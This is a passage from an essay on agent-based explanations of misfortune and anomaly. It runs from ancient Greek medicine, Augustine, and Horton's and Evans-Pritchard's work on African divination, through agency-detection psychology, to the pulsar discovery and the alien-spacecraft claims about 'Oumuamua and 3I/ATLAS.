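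companion text, *Airs, Waters, Places*, contains a version of the argument that is harder to answer. *Medicina e religião*, by Matsui, Marino and Coutinho, describes its discussion of the Scythians, who blamed a god for impotence among their men. The author says that if the gods sent it, it should mostly affect the poor, who offer the gods fewer sacrifices. But it mostly affected the rich, and he attributed this to their riding horses. Greeks and Scythians already believed that gods want sacrifices, so he did not choose the god's aim to suit his conclusion.

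His own theory of the sacred disease was wrong. He thought phlegm should drain from the brain before birth, and if it doesn't, it can later run down into the veins and block the air they carry, making the patient choke, foam and kick. Veins don't carry air, and phlegm doesn't cause epilepsy. But he was right to look in the brain, and he told his readers how to check his theory. Goats get the disease too, he wrote, and anyone who cuts open the head of an affected goat will find the brain wet and foul-smelling. The healers offered no comparable way to check whether Poseidon was involved.

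He was not an atheist either. He ends by saying that diseases are "all divine and all human". Matsui and colleagues describe two readings of this. Diseases may be divine because cold, sun and wind, which are divine and beyond human control, help to cause them, or because each disease has a regular nature of its own. He also accuses the healers of impiety, and says that if a god were the cause, they should have taken patients to the temples to pray. He objected to putting one disease in a special category, and a religious person can share that objection.

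### Three gods for one door

Augustine, a North African bishop, objected to the number of Roman gods in *The City of God*, which he began in about 413. He wrote that one man is enough to guard the door of a house, but the Romans had given the door three gods: Forculus for the door itself, Cardea for the hinges and Limentinus for the threshold. He mocked the implication that Forculus could not manage the hinges and threshold as well. He also counted about a dozen gods for grain, including Seia for the seed underground, Segetia for the growing crop and Tutilina for the grain in storage.

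The door gods fit premise 2 exactly because they are extremely specialised. Their names come from the Latin words for door, hinge and threshold, so someone who knows only a god's name and job knows nothing that would help with any other part of the house.

Romans probably did not use these gods as explanations, though. They were not puzzled about why doors turn on their hinges. They called on gods for protection, and they cared about addressing the right one. Augustine took much of his information from Varro, a scholar who died more than four centuries earlier, and it is unclear how many people ever worshipped Limentinus. Augustine also knew that some educated pagans regarded all the gods as parts or powers of Jupiter, and he argued against that view separately.

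He believed that demons were real and that many pagans were worshipping them. He mocked the Romans for positing too many hidden agents, not for positing them at all.

### Horton's defence of the pantheon

The evidence so far comes from opponents, but the anthropologist Robin Horton, who did his fieldwork among the Kalabari of the Niger Delta, was much more sympathetic to believers. Horton (1967), in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science*, argued that traditional African religions contain theories with the same purpose as scientific ones. Keita (2007), in *Horton Revisited*, quotes him describing that purpose as finding "a limited number of kinds of entity or process" beneath the variety of experience. Physicists do this with molecules and, according to Horton, the Kalabari do it with spirits. Explanations that posit separate agents are supposed to lack this kind of unification.

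Horton names four main kinds of spirit that the Kalabari hold responsible for disease:

- *Heroes* punish offences against the laws of the town.
- *Ancestors* punish offences against relatives.
- *Water-spirits* want personal ties with particular people, and act when those people ignore the signs.
- *Medicine-spirits* act when an enemy sets them on someone.

These agents have stated aims, and what people learn about ancestors from one illness applies to the next. They may also point to something real. Horton thought that quarrels do contribute to illness, and that Western doctors were only beginning to see how important this is. The spirits are also not always independent of one another. *Onitsha History, Kingship and Changing Cultures* summarises an earlier article in which Horton said that the lesser gods of African religions explain local events, but that believers regard everything these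 gods do as a manifestation of one High God's power.

A Kalabari pantheon is therefore a much better theory than a list of unrelated demons. But Horton also found a serious weakness in it. The Kalabari connect each kind of offence with a kind of spirit but hardly connect each kind of spirit with a kind of illness, so the same fever could come from any of the four.

Horton explains why this matters by comparing two patterns. In the first, causes A, B, C and D each have a different effect. If people see the effect of A, remove A and find that nothing changes, the obvious conclusion is that the theory was wrong. In the second, all four causes have the same effect, so if removing A doesn't help, people can always say that the cause was really B.

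In Horton's account, a diviner tells a sick man that a certain spirit is angry, and the man makes the recommended offering. If he doesn't recover, he decides that the diviner was a fraud or incompetent and goes to another, who usually names a different spirit. The new diviner may add that this spirit had maliciously hidden behind the first one. The man can go on to a third diviner and a fourth, and he never counts the failures as evidence against spirits. Anthropologists call such excuses *secondary elaboration*. These excuses closely resemble the additions that philosophers call ad hoc.

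The last diviner in such a series will often seem to have been right. Suppose that patients see a new diviner each month until they recover, and that half of those still ill recover each month whatever anybody does. After three months, seven patients in eight will have recovered, each soon after a diviner named a spirit. Only someone who counted recoveries among people who made no offerings could discover that the offerings had no effect, and Horton says nobody in these communities kept such a count.

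By Horton's standard, the Greek healers had the riskier theory because they connected each symptom with one god. If a patient who cried like a horse had made an offering to Poseidon and got no better, the healers would have had no obvious second god to blame. As far as the Hippocratic author tells us, they avoided this test by not making offerings to the gods they named.

### The granary and the poison oracle

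Horton took much of his account of failed predictions from E. E. Evans-Pritchard, a British anthropologist who lived among the Azande of central Africa in the 1920s. Evans-Pritchard's best-known example, from *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), is a granary that collapsed on the people sitting under it. The Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports, but they also wanted to know why the granary fell at that moment on those people, and their answer was witchcraft.

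The Azande case is awkward for premise 4 because the Azande named an agent and also knew the mechanism. They used the two to answer different questions. An outsider would say that the granary fell because of termites, the people were under it for shade, and the timing was a coincidence. If people sit under a granary for two hours a day and it is equally likely to fall at any time, about one collapse in twelve will hit somebody. That explains why such accidents sometimes happen, but not why this one happened to these people, and the outsider thinks there is nothing more to explain.

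Zande witches are neighbours with an inherited power to harm, not spirits, so the Azande did not need a new kind of being for each misfortune. They used an oracle to find out which neighbour was responsible. The operator gave poison to a chicken and asked the poison to kill the bird if a named person was guilty. For an important question, he repeated the test on a second chicken, this time asking the poison to spare the bird if the person was guilty. The verdict stood only if one chicken died and the other lived.

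This is a well-designed check. Suppose that the poison takes no notice of the question and kills a fraction k of chickens. The two results then contradict each other whenever both birds die or both live:

probability of a contradiction = k² + (1 − k)²

An oracle whose answers were unrelated to the truth would give contradictory results in at least half of all double tests. The Azande did see contradictions, and they explained them by saying that someone had gathered the wrong poison or broken a taboo, that the poison was too old, or that a witch had interfered. The last explanation uses the belief in witches to defend the oracle, while the oracle's verdicts are the evidence for who the witches are.

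Evans-Pritchard insisted that none of this came from stupidity. He wrote, in a passage Horton quotes, that the Azande "reason excellently in the idiom of their beliefs" but have no other idiom in which to doubt them. Horton made this lack of alternatives central to his own theory. He called a culture "closed" if its members know of no alternative to their established beliefs, and "open" if they do. He tells of a missionary who asked an Ijo man to throw away his old gods. The man asked whether the missionary's God wanted people to climb a tall palm tree and then let go.

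On this view, positing agents is less of a problem than having no alternative explanation. Horton says people can be scientific or unscientific about both personal and impersonal causes. He also admits that scientists protect their theories by blaming dirty equipment or a misread meter. But he thinks scientists differ because they keep track of successes and failures, and turn against a theory when the failures mount up.

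### Horton's critics

Horton acknowledged that most responses to his article were unfavourable. Keita sorts the critics using Horton's later replies. Some doubted that the comparison was fair. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu complained that Horton had compared African folk belief with Western science, when he should have compared it with Western folk belief. This objection seems right as far as the contrast between "closed" and "open" cultures goes, since many people in London and New York who read horoscopes have never recorded how often they were right or wrong. Wyatt MacGaffey, who studied western Zaire, goes further and argues that some Western social science about Africa is itself myth. But neither point affects what Horton reported about diviners.

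Other critics deny that religion is an attempt to explain anything. The Symbolists, as Horton called them, treat it as something like poetry, and the Fideists treat it as a commitment to communion with a spiritual being. Keita largely agrees with them. He accepts that magic aims at explanation, prediction and control, but thinks the main purpose of African religion, like that of many others, is to communicate with ancestors and gods. If so, poor predictions are not a good reason to criticize appeals to ancestors.

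Much of religious life must be about communion with gods and spirits rather than explanation. People pray when they have nothing to explain, and Horton himself wrote that spirits often serve as companions, or as characters in plays and masquerades. But the same practice can involve both communion and explanation. A patient who goes from one diviner to the next wants to know what is making him ill and how to stop it. When he makes an offering to end his fever, he relies on a claim about causes, whatever else the offering means to him. The argument against separate agents applies to that claim, not to the rest of his religion.

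### Looking across many societies

Case studies cannot tell us how common such explanations are. To find out, Jackson, Wilbanks and colleagues examined anthropologists' descriptions of 109 societies in *Supernatural Explanations Across the Globe Are More Common for Natural Than Social Phenomena*. They chose six kinds of harmful event: disease, natural hazards and food shortages, which have natural causes, and war, murder and theft, which people cause.

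Two research assistants read the descriptions and recorded whether supernatural explanations of each event were absent, rare or common. "Supernatural" covered gods, ancestors, witches and shamans. To make sure they applied the same standard, both assistants coded the first 20 societies before dividing up the rest. They recorded an explanation as absent only if the source discussed the event itself, so that a society without floods would not count as one that explains floods by natural causes.

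Scimex's *We're more likely to invoke the supernatural to explain natural events* reports figures from the final version of the study, which covered 114 societies. These figures are all higher than those in the earlier version.

| Event | Early version, 109 societies | Published version, 114 societies |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 92% | 96% |
| Natural hazards | 84% | 90% |
| Shortage of food | 78% | 92% |
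| War | 49% | 67% |
| Murder | 45% | 82% |
| Theft | 18% | 26% |

The figure for murder nearly doubles between the versions, so the exact percentages evidently depend a good deal on how researchers read and code the sources. The main result, that every natural event has a higher figure than every social one, is the same in both. In the early version, Jackson and colleagues also found that societies with supernatural explanations of social events always had them for natural events too. Both results fit the idea that people look for a hidden agent mostly when they can't see a human one, since a social event such as a theft usually has a human suspect.

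These figures show that hidden agents are an extremely common explanation for misfortune, but not how many agents each society used. A society that blames one angry god for fever, flood and famine gets the same codes as a society that blames three unrelated spirits, and only the second does what premise 2 describes. The data also don't record whether people had a natural explanation as well, as the Azande did for the granary.

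### An over-sensitive detector

For many years, the most popular explanation among psychologists of why people posit hidden agents came from the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie and the psychologist Justin Barrett. In *Faces in the Clouds* (1993), Guthrie argued that people tend to see human features everywhere because mistaking a bush for a bear is safer than the reverse. Barrett proposed that evolution has given us a *hyperactive agency detection device*, or HADD, which makes us suspect an agent on very slight evidence, and that some of its false alarms turn into beliefs about ghosts and gods. *Religion and Morality* describes a broader version, in which the device also responds to patterns and events that have no clear physical cause.

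Suppose that a predator makes one rustle in a hundred, that ignoring a predator does 1,000 units of harm, and that running from a harmless rustle does 1. Ignoring every rustle then causes an average of 10 units of harm per rustle, while always running causes about 1. Running is the better policy as long as predators make more than about one rustle in a thousand.

But this argument is about what to do, while HADD is supposed to explain what people believe. Someone can run from every rustle while correctly thinking that 99 out of 100 are only the wind. People buy fire insurance without believing their house will burn down. So even if the harms from missing a real agent and from a false alarm are as unequal as Guthrie supposed, evolution could have made us jumpy without making us believe in agents that aren't there.

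Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, say that nearly 30 years of research have produced no good evidence for the device. Its supporters often cite a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living things, and many told stories of jealousy and rescue. Willard and Russell-Wilks object that Heider and Simmel designed the shapes to move like people, and that the students recognised what the film was meant to portray without believing that the triangles had feelings. When later researchers removed some of the lifelike movements, people stopped seeing agents.

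Other experiments measure mistakes directly by showing people a noisy display and asking whether there is a human figure in it. If people had an over-sensitive detector, they should often report figures that aren't there. Willard and Russell-Wilks report that in a set of experiments from 2019, people tended to make the opposite mistake, missing agents when the evidence was ambiguous. People do see faces in clouds and on toast, but the brain corrects the impression within about a quarter of a second.

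One result supports the theory. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* reports several studies in which people with stronger supernatural beliefs more often saw a human figure in displays that had none. But these studies are correlational, so the belief may come first. In a later experiment, people who had been led to expect many voices in noise heard some that weren't there, while those led to expect few missed some that were. Marc Andersen and colleagues found much the same when they sent people into a virtual forest to look for beings. People who already believe a house is haunted should therefore be more likely to think they hear ghosts in it, but this doesn't explain how anyone came to believe in ghosts.

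A defender of HADD can answer that false alarms need not be common. There are few religions compared with the number of times a bush has rustled, so one striking experience in a million might be enough if the story spreads. That may be true, but then the important question is why people keep and elaborate that one story when they forget all the others, and an over-sensitive detector doesn't explain that. The detector also fits poorly with the beliefs it is meant to explain. Many gods have no body to glimpse, and believers often wonder what a god thinks of their behaviour, which a person running from a bear has no need to do.

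### Agents as answers to questions

Willard and Russell-Wilks propose that people posit spirits because they want explanations. When something important happens and no simpler cause is available, people fall back on the kind of cause they know best, a mind with thoughts and wishes. This takes effort and is not automatic. It also gives people a way to respond, since a gift might help if a storm comes from somebody's anger.

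The best evidence for this comes from research on how people think about machines and animals. In studies that Adam Waytz and colleagues published in 2010, people were readier to credit a gadget with a mind when it behaved unpredictably. Willard and Russell-Wilks extend this finding from gadgets to gods, which is a considerable step, since few people who treat a computer as if it had a mind go on to worship it. They suggest that worship develops over later generations. If villagers decide that a disease comes from a spirit, they will ask why the spirit attacks some households and spares others. They might conclude that it hates dirt and start to clean their homes. Fewer people then fall ill, and the villagers take this as proof that the spirit exists.

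In this example a false theory about an agent leads to a correct prediction, because the villagers have given the spirit a definite taste that happens to match the real cause. The theory works as a crude model that would fail only where dirt and disease do not occur together, for instance when clean-looking water carries the infection.

This account also helps explain why such beliefs decline. According to research that Willard and Russell-Wilks cite, people in China gave up rainmaking rituals because they learned a different account of what causes rain, which made the rituals seem implausible, and not because they had counted the failures. This fits Horton's view that people can give up a theory only when they have another to replace it. It also supports Boyle's observation that believers in hidden agents readily accept a clear mechanism once someone offers them one.

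Lightner and Hagen defend believers more strongly in *All Models Are Wrong, and Some Are Religious* (*Human Nature*, 2022). They argue that supernatural explanations are often a sensible response to having very little data, and reject the view that these explanations are by-products of an oversensitive mental system for detecting agents. When data are scarce, a simple, vague theory can predict better than a detailed one because it is less prone to overfitting.

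Suppose a healer treats ten kinds of illness and has seen three patients with each. The true recovery rates typically differ from 60% by 5 percentage points. If the healer estimates each rate from its own three patients, the typical error is about 28 points. If the healer attributes all ten illnesses to angry ancestors and pools the thirty patients, the typical error falls to about 10 points, even though the illnesses do differ.

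This is a good defence of simple theories, and it explains how a sensible person could do well by believing in ancestors. But the healer gains by pooling the patients, and could pool them just as well under the heading "illness". A healer who blamed a different spirit for each of the ten illnesses, and learned about each spirit only from its own three patients, would again make errors of 28 points. Lightner and Hagen's argument therefore supports pantheons with a few kinds of agent, like the one Horton described, and counts against positing a separate agent for each illness.

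They also point out that people in many cultures willingly pay specialists for supernatural explanations, and they take this as a sign that the services are useful. This is weak evidence, because when most patients recover anyway, even a diviner with no useful knowledge will have many satisfied customers.

### Why the origin of a belief does not settle its truth

Explaining psychologically why people believe in spirits doesn't show that there are no spirits, because an idea can be true even if it came from an unreliable source. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists established by other means that benzene does have a ring structure.

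The origin of a belief can still affect how strong it is as evidence. Some people argue that there must be some truth in the belief in spirits because nearly every society holds it. The strength of this argument depends on how probable the belief would be if there were no spirits. If people would invent spirits just as often in a world without any, the Bayes factor is 1, and the belief's popularity isn't evidence either way. An account like Willard and Russell-Wilks's can therefore remove one reason for believing in spirits, but it provides no evidence that they don't exist.

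Barrett is a Christian and sees no conflict between his theory and his faith, since a god who wanted people to believe could have given them minds that readily do so. That may be so, but the same minds have led people to believe in Poseidon, Limentinus and the water-spirits of the Niger Delta. People can't rely on a tendency that leads to so many incompatible beliefs to work out which agents are real, so a believer in any one of them needs further evidence.

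## Pulsars and interstellar objects: the argument applied in astronomy

In the winter of 1967, some radio astronomers at Cambridge seriously considered that an alien civilisation was signalling to Earth. They tested the idea and dropped it within about three weeks, whereas the healers and diviners who blamed gods and spirits for illness rarely named a result that would have shown them to be wrong. Penny (2013), in *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars*, reconstructs the episode from letters, a thesis and later recollections.

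### Pulses from a fixed point in the sky

The telescope was a two-hectare field of wooden poles strung with wire. Antony Hewish had designed it to find quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies, by their flickering. His graduate student Jocelyn Bell helped to build it and checked about 30 metres of paper chart by eye every day. In August 1967 she noticed some "scruff" on the charts that looked like neither a quasar nor interference from Earth. It reappeared whenever the telescope faced the same part of the sky, so its timing matched the movement of the stars rather than the 24-hour cycle of human activity.

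Hewish and Bell set up a faster recorder, but the source disappeared for weeks. It returned on about 28 November, and the chart showed extremely regular pulses about 1.3 seconds apart, each lasting less than 0.3 seconds. Only something smaller than a star could produce such short pulses, and astronomers knew of no object that behaved like this.

Bell Burnell's *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* describes how she and her colleagues first looked for a human source of the pulses. They ruled out radar reflected from the Moon, satellites in odd orbits and a large metal building beside the telescope. Two colleagues then detected the pulses with another telescope, which ruled out an equipment fault. Hewish also asked other observatories whether they were transmitting, since astronomers are among the few people who schedule their work by the stars.

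Early in December, John Pilkington found that the signal occupied a narrow band of frequencies, which swept downwards. Military radars produced such signals, but no known natural source did. Over lunch, the geophysicist Edward Bullard told Hewish that narrow-band signals probably came from intelligent beings. The group had been joking about "little green men" since September, but Hewish now began to take the idea seriously.

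### How the astronomers tested for little green men

Hewish reasoned that aliens would probably live on a planet orbiting a star. Because of the Doppler shift, pulses from the planet would arrive closer together while it moved towards the Earth and farther apart while it moved away. The Earth travels round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. The motion of a similar planet could therefore shorten and lengthen the gap between pulses by up to about 0.13 milliseconds in the course of a year.

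Hewish timed the pulses from about 11 December to 5 January and found only the change that the Earth's own motion produces. The change he was looking for would have been about as large, so his timing was precise enough to reveal a planet like ours.

The test worked because Hewish had assumed something specific about the aliens, that they lived on a planet. He did not need to know what they wanted. His reason for assuming this did not depend on the pulses, so he met Sober's requirement that assumptions about an agent have independent support.

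On 21 December, Hewish and Martin Ryle, the head of the group, discussed how to announce the signal if it turned out to be artificial. Ryle half jokingly suggested burning the records, in case somebody replied and the aliens invaded. Bell walked in on the meeting and went home cross that "some silly lot of little green men" had chosen her telescope while she was trying to finish a PhD.

That evening she went back to work and found more scruff on a chart of a different part of the sky. A few hours later, in the cold, she got the telescope to work properly for five minutes and recorded pulses 1.2 seconds apart. She left for Christmas much happier. As she later put it, two lots of little green men were very unlikely to choose the same improbable frequency, and the same time, to signal to the same planet. In January she found a third and a fourth source.

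Two independent civilisations signalling in this way are much less probable than one, just as two independent spirits are less probable than one. But if one natural object of a certain kind exists, many others probably do too. It is less of a coincidence than it looks that both civilisations would use similar frequencies, because Jocelyn Bell Burnell's telescope received only a limited range and could not have found aliens who transmitted outside it. It would still be strange for two unconnected civilisations each to send pulses about a second apart.

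Her argument works against *separate* civilisations but not against a single civilisation with many beacons, because that idea requires assuming only once that a civilisation exists and likes regular pulses. Anyone who proposed it would have had the beginnings of a working model, and could have looked for signs that the beacons were connected, such as a shared pattern in their timing.

The second source was one of several reasons for dropping the alien explanation. Another was that Hewish had failed to find a planet. Peter Scheuer added a third when he pointed out that thin gas between the stars slows low radio frequencies more than high ones. A pulse that starts with many frequencies at once therefore arrives with the high ones first, and looks like a narrow band sweeping downwards. The sweep that had impressed Bullard had arisen on the way to Earth. The same gas makes a source twinkle,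 which explained why the signal sometimes vanished.

By the first week of January Hewish had given up the idea of an intelligent origin. He did not think of neutron stars, the collapsed cores of dead stars, until the middle of the month, so he rejected the idea before he had a natural explanation of the pulses. This was reasonable, because the signs of intelligence had mostly gone and the one clear test had come out against it.

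Penny concedes that the grounds were "not totally conclusive". The aliens might have put their transmitter far from any star, or there might be many civilisations. Faustus made the same kind of additions for his demons. Penny still thinks the astronomers judged well, because an artificial signal should have shown some other sign of its origin, such as deliberate changes in strength.

The participants disagree about how serious the episode was. Bell Burnell told Penny that the explanation was "always tongue in cheek, or a joke". Penny thinks that what Hewish and Ryle said at the time and afterwards proves it was not always a joke, and that the group's members did not all hear the same conversations. If Penny is right, the case counts against a strong version of premise 4, because suspecting an agent led Hewish to make a new measurement instead of ending his search.

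Once astronomers understood the mechanism behind pulsars, they could use them to test Einstein's theory of gravity. A pulsar is a spinning neutron star that sweeps a beam across the Earth at each turn, and it keeps time extremely well. *Astronomical Anomalies* (Villarroel and Marcy, 2023) describes a test that used a pulsar orbiting another neutron star. The orbit was shrinking just as it should if the pair was losing energy as gravitational waves.

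### Aliens of the gaps and the opposite mistake

The Cambridge group avoided what astronomers call an "aliens of the gaps" approach, in which people credit aliens with whatever nobody can yet explain. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) warn against it in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, starting from Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. A hypothesis about such technology may be impossible to disprove, and its only support may be that something is unexplained and that aliens might exist. Kipping and Wright likewise compare this reasoning with the god of the gaps.

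Wright and colleagues also reject the opposite habit of assuming that everything astronomers see is natural. That assumes aliens have no detectable effect on the universe, which is one of the things a search is meant to test.

Vidal (2013), in *The Beginning and the End*, uses "artificiality-of-the-gaps" for the mistake of seeing aliens where there are none, and "naturality-of-the-gaps" for the mistake of missing any that exist. The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky had advised treating every object as natural until someone proves otherwise. Vidal objects that nobody can ever tell when the natural explanations have run out. He recommends assuming at the outset that a strange phenomenon may be either natural or artificial.

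This is good advice about which hypotheses to consider, but it doesn't tell us how probable each one is. So far, every artificial source that astronomers have identified has been human. In one of Villarroel and Marcy's examples, a radio telescope picked up strange quarter-second bursts only on weekdays during office hours. They came from two microwave ovens at the observatory, whose doors people were opening too early. Vidal gives an example of the opposite mistake from 1989, when astronomers attributed rapid pulses caused by human interference to a pulsar left by an exploded star.

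Villarroel and Marcy also discuss Boyajian's Star, which dims irregularly. In 2016 Jason Wright and others suggested that a swarm of huge alien structures might be passing in front of it. Large solid structures would block all colours about equally, whereas fine dust blocks more blue light than red, so measuring the dimming in several colours was a fair test of the proposal. Astronomers made these measurements, and the result fitted dust.

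Wright and colleagues' own search avoids assumptions about what aliens want. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. By the laws of thermodynamics, a civilisation that used most of its star's light would have to give off the same amount of energy as heat, whatever it did with the energy, and this heat would show up as infrared radiation. If a galaxy gives off little infrared radiation, astronomers can rule out such civilisations throughout most of it. A galaxy that gives off a lot would need further study, since warm dust also glows in the infrared.

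Wright later took a milder view of aliens of the gaps. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) calls this approach a perfectly reasonable way to come up with hypotheses if people reason soundly and, ideally, suggest specific tests.

### 'Oumuamua and the explanations nobody has thought of

In 2017 astronomers found the first object known to have entered the solar system from outside, and named it 'Oumuamua. *The Loeb Scale* (Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb, 2025) lists its oddities. Its brightness varied by a factor of ten as it rotated once every eight hours, which suggests a very long or very flat shape. Something besides gravity was accelerating it, by 0.0049 millimetres per second squared at the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 1/1,200 of the Sun's pull there. Escaping gas pushes comets in this way, but telescopes detected no gas or dust around 'Oumuamua.

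In 2018 Shmuel Bialy and Abraham Loeb, of Harvard University, suggested that sunlight was pushing 'Oumuamua and that the object might be an alien light sail. Sunlight pushes so weakly that even a perfect mirror could accelerate as much as 'Oumuamua did only if it weighed no more than about 1.8 kilograms per square metre, roughly the weight of a sheet of aluminium 0.7 millimetres thick. The suggestion was therefore quite definite, but 'Oumuamua was gone before anyone could measure its thickness.

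Most astronomers prefer a natural explanation for 'Oumuamua. Skeptic's *Interstellar Interlopers* reports the suggestion that gas was escaping from it. In 2023 Jennifer Bergner and Darryl Seligman proposed that the gas was hydrogen, produced from the object's ice by radiation in space, and that telescopes would have missed it. Others dispute this, and nobody can now check it on 'Oumuamua itself.

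The philosopher Christopher Cowie argues that the failure of the available natural explanations would not by itself support an alien one. One reason is that there may be *unconceived alternatives*, natural explanations that nobody has thought of yet. The hydrogen proposal came six years after the discovery, so a list of natural explanations made in 2017 would not have included it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the starting probabilities matter. Suppose that, before observing an odd object, someone assigns a 90% probability to its being a natural kind of object that astronomers know about, 9.99% to a natural kind they have not thought of, and 0.01% to alien technology. The observations then prove to be 1,000 times less probable if the object is a known kind than if it is either of the others. The probability of alien technology rises tenfold, but only to about 0.1%, while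 that of an unknown natural kind rises to about 99%. If both had started at 5%, each would end up just under 50%.

People who disagree about 'Oumuamua may therefore agree about every measurement. Villarroel and Marcy point out that opinions would be very different if astronomers had already found radio beacons in many directions. They think scientists are biased against the spacecraft explanation, partly because of the publicity it attracts. That may be so, but even an unbiased scientist could give that explanation a low prior probability, because nobody has ever found an alien artefact.

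The light sail hypothesis also led to no specific prediction about the next interstellar object. That object, 2I/Borisov, arrived in 2019 and was plainly a comet, though unusually rich in carbon monoxide.

### What the spacecraft hypothesis predicted about 3I/ATLAS

The third interstellar object, 3I/ATLAS, allows a better test because the spacecraft hypothesis was in print months before the most important observations. Astronomers discovered the object on 1 July 2025. Later that month, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025), in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, listed nine considerations for a technological origin. They called the paper "largely a pedagogical exercise" and said the object was by far most likely natural, and probably a comet.

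They also predicted specific dates and a figure in advance, which few people who posit hidden agents have done. If the object or a probe from it was heading for the Earth, the best time for it to arrive would be between 21 November and 5 December 2025. To steer gently into Jupiter's path, the object would need an acceleration of about 1.17 millimetres per second squared, adjusted to the Earth's distance from the Sun.

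Nobody saw anything arrive. *Nongravitational Motion of 3I/ATLAS Far from the Sun* (Królikowska, Spada and Dones, 2026) compares several estimates of the object's acceleration. The estimates based on the longest run of observations are about 0.0011 millimetres per second squared, which is roughly a thousandth of what the Jupiter manoeuvre needed and less than a quarter of 'Oumuamua's acceleration.

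Two of the original nine considerations were that the object was too large to be an asteroid and that it showed no sign of gas. Later observations removed both. *Post-perihelion Photometric and Spectroscopic Monitoring of the Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS* (2026) reports the same carbon compounds as in ordinary comets and estimates the size of the object's solid core from its acceleration. *Dust Activity Evolution and Constraints on Icy Grains in the Interstellar Comet* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast the object lost dust before and after its closest approach to the Sun on 29 October 2025.

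| | Summer 2025 | Later observations |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | None detected | Carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide, water and carbon compounds |
| Diameter | About 20 km, if an asteroid | About 0.9 to 1.3 km for the solid core |
| Dust lost per second | 0.3 to 6 kg | 123 to 203 kg before closest approach, 596 to 1,412 kg after |
| Acceleration (mm/s²) | 1.17 needed to reach Jupiter | About 0.0011 |
| Arrival at Earth | 21 November to 5 December 2025, if heading here | None seen |

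The comet hypothesis did much better. Eldadi and colleagues had themselves calculated in August 2025 that if the object was a comet, its core should have a radius below about 0.6 kilometres, because larger ones ought to be too rare for us to have encountered one so soon. The estimate of 0.45 to 0.65 kilometres fits well. Even if it is wrong by a factor of two, the core is far less than 20 kilometres across.

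Królikowska and colleagues show that the comet's acceleration is real but that measurements of its position cannot settle which ice drives it. Models based on water ice fit about as well as models based on ices that evaporate more easily. This uncertainty leaves very little room for an "aliens of the gaps" argument, because astronomers have detected several gases streaming from the comet by their light and are asking only how much each one contributes at different distances from the Sun.

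These results do not rule out every kind of spacecraft. A probe could have reached the Earth unseen. Hibberd and colleagues mention Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which a human ship disguises itself as a comet by growing a crust and giving off gas. A hostile blog post, *The illogical logic of Avi Loeb and the 3I/ATLAS clown show* (2025), quotes Loeb on a possible "Trojan Horse", a technological object that "masquerades as a natural comet". If the disguise is good enough, no observation of gas and dust can favour the comet over the ship, and the prior probabilities are the only grounds for preferring one explanation.

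### Oddities added afterwards

Most of the evidence offered that the comet is a spacecraft consists of features that defenders of the idea interpreted after seeing them. The comet's orbit lies within 5 degrees of the Earth's orbital plane, though it travels in the opposite direction, and Hibberd and colleagues put the chance of this at 0.2%. They also calculated a 0.005% chance that it would pass as close as it did to Venus, Mars and Jupiter, by multiplying one probability for each planet (5.53%, 3.97% and 2.20%).

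The multiplication would be right if somebody had fixed the three planets and three limits beforehand, but the limits came from the comet's own path. A closer pass of Venus and a wider pass of Mars could have given the same product and looked just as remarkable. Counting all such combinations raises the chance 60-fold, to about 0.3%. The chance is higher still if any three of the eight planets would have counted.

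This is still a small chance, but every object has many features. Someone who checks 100 independent features, each with a 1% chance of occurring, has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' website, accuses Loeb of this kind of reasoning about the comet's orbit and compares it to a fallacy about lotteries, in which someone is amazed that a ticket won because that particular ticket was very unlikely to win.

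A feature that is rare among comets is evidence of technology only if a spacecraft would be more likely to have it. Hibberd and colleagues suggest motives that would lead a spacecraft to take the comet's path. A flat orbit would give it access to the planets, passing behind the Sun would let it brake unseen, and keeping its distance from the Earth would help it avoid attention. But if the comet had come close to us, a believer could have said that the aliens were interested in us. Because the motives were inferred from the path, the path cannot also count as a successful prediction.

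Loeb's list of anomalies grew as astronomers observed the comet. It had seven entries by early October 2025. Later that month, observers found that the comet looked bluer than the Sun. Futurism quotes Loeb adding this "as a ninth anomaly" and asking whether the object had a power source hotter than the Sun. Nobody had predicted that a spacecraft would look blue, but comets often look blue-green near the Sun because molecules of two carbon atoms glow in that colour.

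Bolin, Cooke and colleagues (2026) observed the comet from July 2025 to May 2026 for *Comprehensive Visible and Near-infrared Keck and Gemini Monitoring and Characterization*. They found that the ratio of this molecule to cyanogen, another common comet gas, nearly doubled between September and late November. The comet's overall colours were reddish and much the same before and after its closest approach to the Sun.

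By 25 November the list had 13 entries, according to New Space Economy's *3I/ATLAS Anomalies* (2025). One was that the comet's closest distance to Jupiter would match Jupiter's Hill radius, the distance within which a planet's gravity can hold a moon. The probability of this is listed as 0.00004. Hibberd and colleagues had published a closest distance of about 54 million kilometres in July without remarking on the match. Anyone looking for a meaningful distance has many to choose from, including the orbits of Jupiter's moons and the reach of its magnetic field.

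IBTimes UK's *What If 3I/ATLAS Is AI/ATLAS?* later reported 18 anomalies. Jason Wright, who had himself proposed an alien hypothesis for Boyajian's Star, rejected Loeb's case in *Loeb’s 3I/ATLAS “Anomalies” Explained*. He complained that by putting the probability of a spacecraft at around 40%, Loeb could worry people while denying that he had claimed it was one. IFLScience's *Avi Loeb Says Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Is Most Likely Natural* reported that, as the comet moved away from the Earth, Loeb agreed it was "most likely natural" but added that there was still a lot we don't understand about it.

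In Lakatos's terms, the spacecraft programme began by making novel predictions and then degenerated. Astronomers could look for the dated arrival and the Jupiter acceleration, but the programme's later claims about the blue colour and the Hill radius explained things they had already seen or calculated.

### The Loeb Scale

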